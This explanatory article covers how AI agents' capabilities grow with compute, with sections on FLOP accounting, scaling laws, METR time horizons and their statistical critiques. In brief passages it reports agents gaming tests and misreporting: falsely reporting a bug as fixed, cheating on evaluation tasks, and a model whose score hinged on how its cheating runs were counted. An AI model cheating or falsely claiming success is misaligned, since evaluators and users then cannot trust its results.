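# How the capabilities of AI agents scale with compute

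## What is an AI agent, and where is compute spent on it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking many actions in a row. On its own, a language model turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it take an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, then returns the result and prompts it for the next action, until the task ends. Agents now write software, gather information online and operate office programs. What they can do depends heavily on computation, or compute. Developers use compute once to make the model, and each run uses more.

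*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. It also gives a simpler engineering definition, in which an agent is a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that wraps around the model. The harness assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and repeats these steps without a person directing each one. Many researchers call it the scaffold.

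### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer combines a discount code with free shipping, and a programmer hands the complaint to an agent. The scaffold combines the complaint, standing instructions and a list of available tools into an opening text. The model reads this and writes a few lines of reasoning, followed by a command to search the shop's code for the word "discount". The model can only write the command, so the scaffold recognises it, runs it on a computer and adds the output to the end of the text. The model then reads the whole text again, including the search results, and writes a command to open one of the files.

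A few rounds later it has found a function that subtracts the discount twice. It writes a corrected version and asks for the shop's automated tests. One test that used to pass now fails, because the invoice page relied on the old behaviour. The model reads the error message, changes the invoice code as well and runs the tests again. This time they all pass. The model writes a short summary instead of another command, and the scaffold treats that as the signal to stop. The loop can also end badly. The agent may report success with the bug still there, or it may run out of its token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt. (A token is the unit in which models read and write text, roughly a short word or part of one.)

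The model itself does not change during this process. Everything the agent has learned about the shop by step 40 is in its context, the accumulated text, which gets longer with every step.

The model's general programming skill comes from training, which adjusts the very large set of numbers, called parameters, that make up the model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Bug fixing suits RL because tests can score an attempt without a human reading it. Running the finished model is called inference, and the bug fix above consists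 entirely of inference.

### Counting the computation

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb for inference follows from how models work, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, sets it out. To process one token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so

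$$\text{inference FLOP} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The word "active" is there because many models now send each token through only part of the network. Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Processing a token therefore takes about 64 billion FLOP, rather than the 2 trillion it would take if the model used every parameter.

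Training costs about three times as much per token:

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition also used in inference. The other four come from working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward direction. As in inference, only the active part of the network counts. The formula fits pretraining best. In RL, the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, so the figure is nearer 8 than 6, and higher still if the developer discards some attempts.

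A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it uses 50 million tokens on one hard task, the attempt uses 10¹⁹ FLOP. A large training run might use 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as ten million such attempts.

A single attempt, even a very long one, uses almost no compute compared with training the model, so a developer that wants to test the limits of its model can easily let it run a hundred times longer on a few tasks. But if a million customers each started one 50-million-token task a day, inference would use as much compute in ten days as the whole training run.

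These calculations leave out attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to the earlier ones. The compute attention uses per token grows in proportion to the length of the context, so the compute it uses on a whole context grows roughly with the square of the length. This matters a lot for agents, whose contexts can be long. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion output tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, given 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, a plausible length for a coding agent, the estimate was 500 million. The longer request contains about 14 times as many tokens but takes 40 times as much chip time, or nearly three times as much per token.

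Caching has the opposite effect, and a larger one. In the bug fix, the model rereads its whole context at each step, but the software stores intermediate results for the tokens already there and computes only the new ones. This makes a figure like "50 million tokens" ambiguous. If an agent takes 500 steps and adds 400 tokens to its context at each, the context grows to 200,000 tokens and averages 100,000 over the run. Counting everything the model reads at every step therefore gives 50 million tokens. With a perfect cache, only 200,000 of those need fresh computation, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, excluding attention. That is 250 times less than in the worked example, which holds only for an agent that processes 50 million new tokens. Real agents fall between these two cases. When Epoch AI converted programmers' spending into tokens, it assumed that 80% of the input was billed at the lower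 price for cached text.

FLOP counts also leave out the time chips spend moving data. A model generates tokens one at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the parameters and the stored context from memory. For Kimi K2.6, this fetching limits generation speed more than the arithmetic does. When the chips serve many users at once, those users can share each fetch of the parameters, but the chips must still fetch each user's context separately. The training formula is good enough for comparing training runs, but the inference formula can be off by a factor of a hundred unless one knows which tokens the count includes.

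Neither formula covers the experiments that developers run but never release. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates research from training and inference in its estimates of how five of the largest developers use compute.

### The original scaling laws

Before language models worked as agents, researchers asked the narrower question of how much better a model gets at predicting text as compute grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula that answers this kind of question. Early scaling laws were power laws, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value.

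Power laws are easiest to see on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP looks as wide as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step adds ten times as much compute. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Graphs of AI progress usually have a logarithmic axis for compute, which makes them easy to misread. When a score climbs steadily along that axis, each further gain takes a multiple of the extra compute needed for the one before.

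Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured loss. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then the logarithm of that probability with the sign reversed; the loss is the average over all the tokens. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. When the size of the model suited the compute C, they found

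$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute thus cut the loss by about 11%. This improvement is small but remarkably regular, and some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven factors of ten. According to the paper, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

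$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. The lesson was to grow both at the same rate, which worked out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

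DeepMind tested this against its large model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on text prediction and on most of the other tests the team tried. Developers have since deliberately departed from the 20-to-1 ratio. A smaller model trained on more text needs more training compute to reach the same loss, but it then uses less compute for each token it processes, and agents process a great many tokens.

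Neither law predicts whether an agent will fix the bug in the online shop. Loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, so a comma counts as much as the one symbol that makes a program right or wrong. A drop from 1.99 to 1.94 could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from real progress on something difficult, and the average does not show which. A task, by contrast, succeeds or fails as a whole, after many steps that depend on each other. The laws also describe only pretraining. RL can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting web pages, and the formulas have no term for the scaffold or how long the agent may run. Lower loss tends to go with better performance, as it did for Chinchilla, but researchers have to test agents directly to measure how much better they get, for example in the length of the tasks they can finish.

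### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. The report lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers rarely publish this figure, so there may have been larger runs. If the trend has held, the largest runs of late 2026 are several times bigger than Grok 4's.

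The growth comes from more chips, better chips and longer training runs, but runs may soon stop getting longer. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI attributes around a third of all scaling since 2018 to this. There are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on the current trend runs would reach that length around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). After that, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

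The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about 6-fold a year in 2023. There are some signs that growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates by comparing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s.

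Training compute can grow fivefold a year while chip output grows 2.5-fold partly because training runs are getting longer, and partly because the leading developers have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The leading developers' share cannot keep growing indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that most AI compute is still outside the top laboratories, but that they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on global chip production.

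Computing power alone is a poor guide to the capacity to run agents, because memory matters so much. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined an index of inference performance with data on chip sales. Capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6× over the year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×.

Demand may be growing even faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people and companies want was growing roughly tenfold a year. It called its evidence imperfect because the totals mix small models with large ones, and better small models both replace large ones and create new uses. It also estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently doubled about every month. On the supply side, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that the compute produced over the following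 two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of the day, or billions on cheaper ones. If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects the shortage to be worst for the long contexts that agents need, and the price of tokens from the largest models to rise.

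## How is an agent's ability measured, and how fast has it grown?

Ability has no natural unit, unlike compute, which is measured in FLOP. The simplest measure is the share of tasks an agent passes on a fixed test, but scores from different tests are hard to compare, and a score stops rising once agents pass nearly everything. In 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed a measure in minutes and hours instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, and each agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's chart of these horizons against model release dates has become the best-known picture of AI progress.

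### From timed experts to a fitted curve

The measurement starts with a suite of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks in the original suite took a person about a second and the longest took 16 hours. A short task might be to look up a fact, and a longer one to write a function or train a small model. METR hires and times professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of one, two and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes.

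The agent then attempts the tasks, with generally the same instructions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks. They then run the agent six independent times on every task in the main set, limiting the tokens and time for each run. The original measurements used around eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Afterwards, staff look for runs in which the agent cheated and check that its token budget was large enough. They end up with a pass or failure for each run, paired with a human time for the same task.

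To turn the list into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that researchers also use to analyse exam results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the agent's fitted chance of completing it, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. On a task of length h, the ratio t/h is 1, so the chance is one half whatever the value of k. To find the 80% horizon, one sets P to 0.8. Then (t/h)ᵏ has to equal 1/4, which gives

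$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/k}$$

METR's January 2026 estimate of h for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. The 80% horizon would be a quarter of that, or 80 minutes, if k were 1, but about 32 minutes if k were 0.6. Two agents with the same h can therefore differ a lot in the length of task they can do reliably.

Real agents have fallen between these two values of k. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Together, these horizons imply a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an 8-hour one. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, but METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the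 result.

METR uses the logistic curve to summarize the data and does not derive it from a theory of how agents fail. A constant chance of failing per minute of work, for instance, would produce a curve of a different shape. Critics have tested, among other things, whether the logistic curve summarizes the data well.

### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

A five-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and the agent may finish sooner. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write in one go what a programmer would write in stages, and they look fewer things up. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging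 a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that people can understand only if they remember what they have already tried.

The 50% success rate that defines an agent's time horizon is also an average over tasks, many of which the agent either always or never completes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Retrying a failed task as long as the agent's horizon therefore helps less than the 50% rate suggests.

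The time horizon is best read as a measure of performance on self-contained technical tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a full day of an employee's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart for often implying that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, an interpretation METR also rejects. The people METR times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who knows the project would often need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

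### The record up to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons for models released since 2019 and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. Growth looked roughly 20% faster when they used only models from 2023 onwards, and there were signs of a doubling every four months in 2024. METR's announcement of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reports a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems with estimated human times. Growth was exponential on both sets, but its rate depended a good deal on the tasks.

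METR's next version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, made that dependence easier to see. METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. It also revised 53 others. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for five of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

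| Model | Released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wide. Even with the larger suite, the one for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to twelve. Adding the new tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, although the model had not changed. In early January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's authors, gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. By the end of the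 month, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes. That half-hour change is tiny compared with the interval, which is a good reason to ignore the minutes in such figures.

METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to chance. At the same time, it had switched the software that runs the tests, but this mattered less. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did slightly but significantly better with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them.

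The revisions lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for recent ones, so the fitted line became steeper. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (with an interval of 107 to 161). METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and so measure a slightly different thing.

| Suite | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
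|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.6-fold |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Update of November 2026 | frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The 17-fold figure is the least trustworthy because it is based on less than two years of models. Without it, the more recent estimates range from about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Training compute for frontier models has grown about 5-fold a year, so horizons have probably grown somewhat faster than compute. METR's chart plots horizons against release date, so it cannot show how much of the growth came from compute.

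### The suite runs out of hard tasks

Agents soon became too capable for the existing tests to measure reliably. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken its contractors eight hours or less. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

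A test can locate an agent's horizon only if the agent fails often enough, and by then the best agents failed few of the tasks. According to the formula, if all 31 long tasks took exactly 16 hours and k was 0.8, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would pass about 21 of them and an agent with an 80-hour horizon about 24. A couple of faulty scoring programs or badly guessed human times could produce or hide a difference of three tasks.

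Cheating was a separate problem because the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how one scored the runs in which it had cheated. For a while METR had to judge new models in other ways. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically. The main evidence was the model's strong performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and what Anthropic's staff told METR in a questionnaire and an interview. This is reasonable evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't provide a number to plot on the chart.

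On 20 November 2026, METR published TH2, a new suite that includes tasks it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, though models did much worse on a group of new tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

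A working week is about 40 hours, seven or eight times the January estimate for Opus 4.5. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an increase of that size takes about ten and a half months, so the two figures agree well. But they come from different task suites, and Faisal gives no uncertainty interval for the newer figure. Most of the human completion times in the newer suite are also estimates, so "about a working week" could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

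### How good are the human times?

Estimated times were common even before TH2. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, experts estimated the times for 29% of all 228 tasks, rather than measuring them. The share is highest among the long tasks, which now matter most because they distinguish the best agents.

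*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tested how much uncertainty in the human task times affects METR's time horizons. METR's own fit treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis gives each time an uncertainty that depends on how many people attempted the task, how much their times differed and whether anyone succeeded. This widens the confidence intervals for the horizons by a modest 14%. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Taking them into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish.

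Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR believes its times probably overstate how long the tasks would take an expert, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional doing similar work in an ordinary job. Nobody has measured the net effect of the two biases.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is because if all human times are too short by the same factor, all horizons are too short by that factor too, which moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the factor varies with task length.

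ErnestScribbler suggests one possible error of this kind. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger professionals, its measured times would be too short, especially for long tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. If, for illustration, the true times rose as the 1.1th power of the measured ones, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of 119 days. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data. Until someone tests for it, the speed of growth is still the best-supported part of the record, and the horizon of any single model should be read as correct to within about a factor of two.

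### Does each doubling mean the same?

Even with perfect human times, there would still be a question about whether each agent's curve should have its own value of k, as in METR's original method. In a research note for METR in March 2026, Barry compared this method with a version in which all agents share one value. He used cross-validation, which means fitting a curve to some of the tasks and using it to predict the rest, and the shared value gave better predictions. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared version did better on 11 of them.

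If k is the same for every agent, then by the formula above the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about which agents are more reliable. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to the method, as the gap between 80 and 32 minutes in the worked case suggests. In a February 2026 critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Moss argued that METR's 80% figures were wrong by a factor of about ten. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that March. The choice of method usually matters less for the 50% horizon, which lies in the middle of the curve.

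Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, then questioned a deeper assumption. The logistic formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks should add as much difficulty for an agent as going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. They dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. They used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never decrease as human time increases.

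The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for agents than two-minute ones. Because that stretch spans a factor of 15, or almost four doublings, an agent that crossed it appeared to improve greatly on METR's chart, although its success rates on tasks of any given length had changed much less.

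The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their findings supports a version of it. Their method scores each model's ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting to minutes. When they put these scores on METR's scale, the two sets of numbers were almost identical. METR's trend line therefore seems to be a good record of general ability on this suite, even where its values in minutes are misleading.

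By the same reasoning, long horizons are uncertain, and more data on short tasks would not remove this uncertainty. The line was fairly straight up to about a day, but it may not stay straight for tasks of a week or a month. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise quickly with little real improvement, while a steep stretch would make them rise slowly even if agents improved a lot. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time for every new suite, which would reveal either. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate, so their results don't answer objections on those points.

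Statisticians can also disagree about the shape of the growth. METR compared an exponential trend with linear and hyperbolic ones (a hyperbolic trend speeds up until it reaches infinity at a fixed date) and found that the exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better. It rules out fitting a curve that levels off because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. Moss's critique argued that the data could not distinguish between the possible trajectories. The dispute makes little difference to the record so far, but it matters a great deal for forecasts.

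### The missing y-axis

Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no chart of AI capability, including METR's, has a good vertical axis. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall require what statisticians call an interval scale, on which each extra unit represents the same amount, as with degrees Celsius for temperature. Benchmark scores do not form such a scale for capability. If the task were to make scientific breakthroughs, raising the success rate from 0 to 5% would transform the world, and raising it further would matter far less. On another test, the last few points might be the ones that matter. According to Lewis, scores can show fairly well that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

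The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is an example, since it shows that two equal steps on METR's chart were not equally hard. Lewis's argument doesn't rule out more modest claims about the hours themselves, which are real units. If an agent's horizon goes from one hour to ten, and the human times are accurate, it can do tasks of a certain kind that take people ten times as long, which may be exactly what an employer cares about. The argument applies when someone treats the hours as a measure of general capability and concludes that the agent has become ten times as capable. It applies especially to claims that growth is "accelerating", because a curve that bends upwards on one scale can be straight on another.

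The main alternative to METR's chart has this problem in a purer form. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its main advantage is reach. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, because the old one would fail everything on the new tests and the new one would pass everything on the old. If models from the years between took both kinds of test, a statistical method can link them in a chain. Each model gets a capability score C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, all chosen so that the model's expected score on the benchmark comes as close as possible to the real one:

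$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

METR's formula is a special case. Replacing C with the logarithm of h, D with the logarithm of t and a with k gives P(t) exactly. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes a human, as timed or as estimated by an expert, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores. The ECI therefore needs no human times and can include almost any benchmark. But its points have no meaning outside the index, whereas METR can translate its results into hours.

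Anthropic has a related index for its own models, the AECI, which has become important evidence on whether progress is speeding up. METR used it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for that ratio and says the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Because the whole interval is above 1, it is decent evidence that scores began rising faster. The evidence that progress is nearly twice as fast is weaker, since that claim assumes a point near the top of the index is worth the same as a point lower down. METR based its wider conclusions about Anthropic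 largely on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot use it to check the index.

People also used the ECI to fill the gap in METR's chart between May and November, by converting newer scores into hours based on how scores and horizons had moved together in the past. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) includes a conversion that gives the best models on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam criticizes this figure because it is more than a hundred times what he finds in company data on real work. It is also uncertain because it lies beyond the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its measurements, and because it concerns the 80% horizon, which depends most on the choice of curve. A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee that a model meets the standards of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real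 work?*, tried the two top models on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### Horizons outside software

The ECI covers a broader range of tasks, but it doesn't measure ability in units of time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) kept the time measure and applied it to more fields, because METR considered the original study's narrow range of tasks an important limitation. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but their levels were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so the same agent could have a horizon of days in one kind of work and minutes in another. A horizon is therefore almost meaningless without its domain, and the figures in the tables above apply only to software and neighbouring fields.

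The method fails in some fields because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. The link is strong on METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch, but METR found little correlation between human time and agents' success on questions about videos. A person may spend an hour watching a film to answer a question about one scene, and that hour reflects the film's length more than the question's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which reported a weak link across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. One can still fit a curve to such data and read off a 50% point, but the curve is nearly flat, so a small change in the agent's success rate moves the horizon by hours.

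## Why do more reliable steps make much longer tasks possible?

A long task has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin it. An agent that becomes slightly less likely to make a mistake at each step may therefore be able to finish a much longer task. Simple arithmetic shows why time horizons can grow several-fold a year while scores on short questions rise by only a point or two.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the outcome of one step has no effect on the next, and any mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, one sets pⁿ to 0.5 and takes logarithms of both sides, which gives

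$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When mistakes are rare, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The agent in the third row can do tasks ten times as long as the agent in the second row, but on a test of single steps they would score 99.9% and 99%. A reader who saw only those scores could easily conclude that progress had stalled.

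*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that the length of tasks can grow exponentially even as gains on short tests shrink. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires step accuracy to rise from 98.9% to 99.5%, and doubling again to 256 steps requires only 99.7%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where one of his slides described language models of this kind as "doomed". For any fixed p below 1, pⁿ does shrink towards zero as tasks get longer. But p has changed from one model to the next, and a small rise in p lets a model complete much longer tasks.

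### A half-life for agents

METR's tasks are not divided into equal steps, so testing the idea on them requires restating it in terms of the time a person would need. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the agent's 50% horizon would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

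The proposal explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The proposal also implies that halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of success. This explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

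Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. The more exact ratio is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. The table compares this prediction with METR's measurements. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo gives those for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are the ones METR listed in February 2026, on its larger task suite.

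| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

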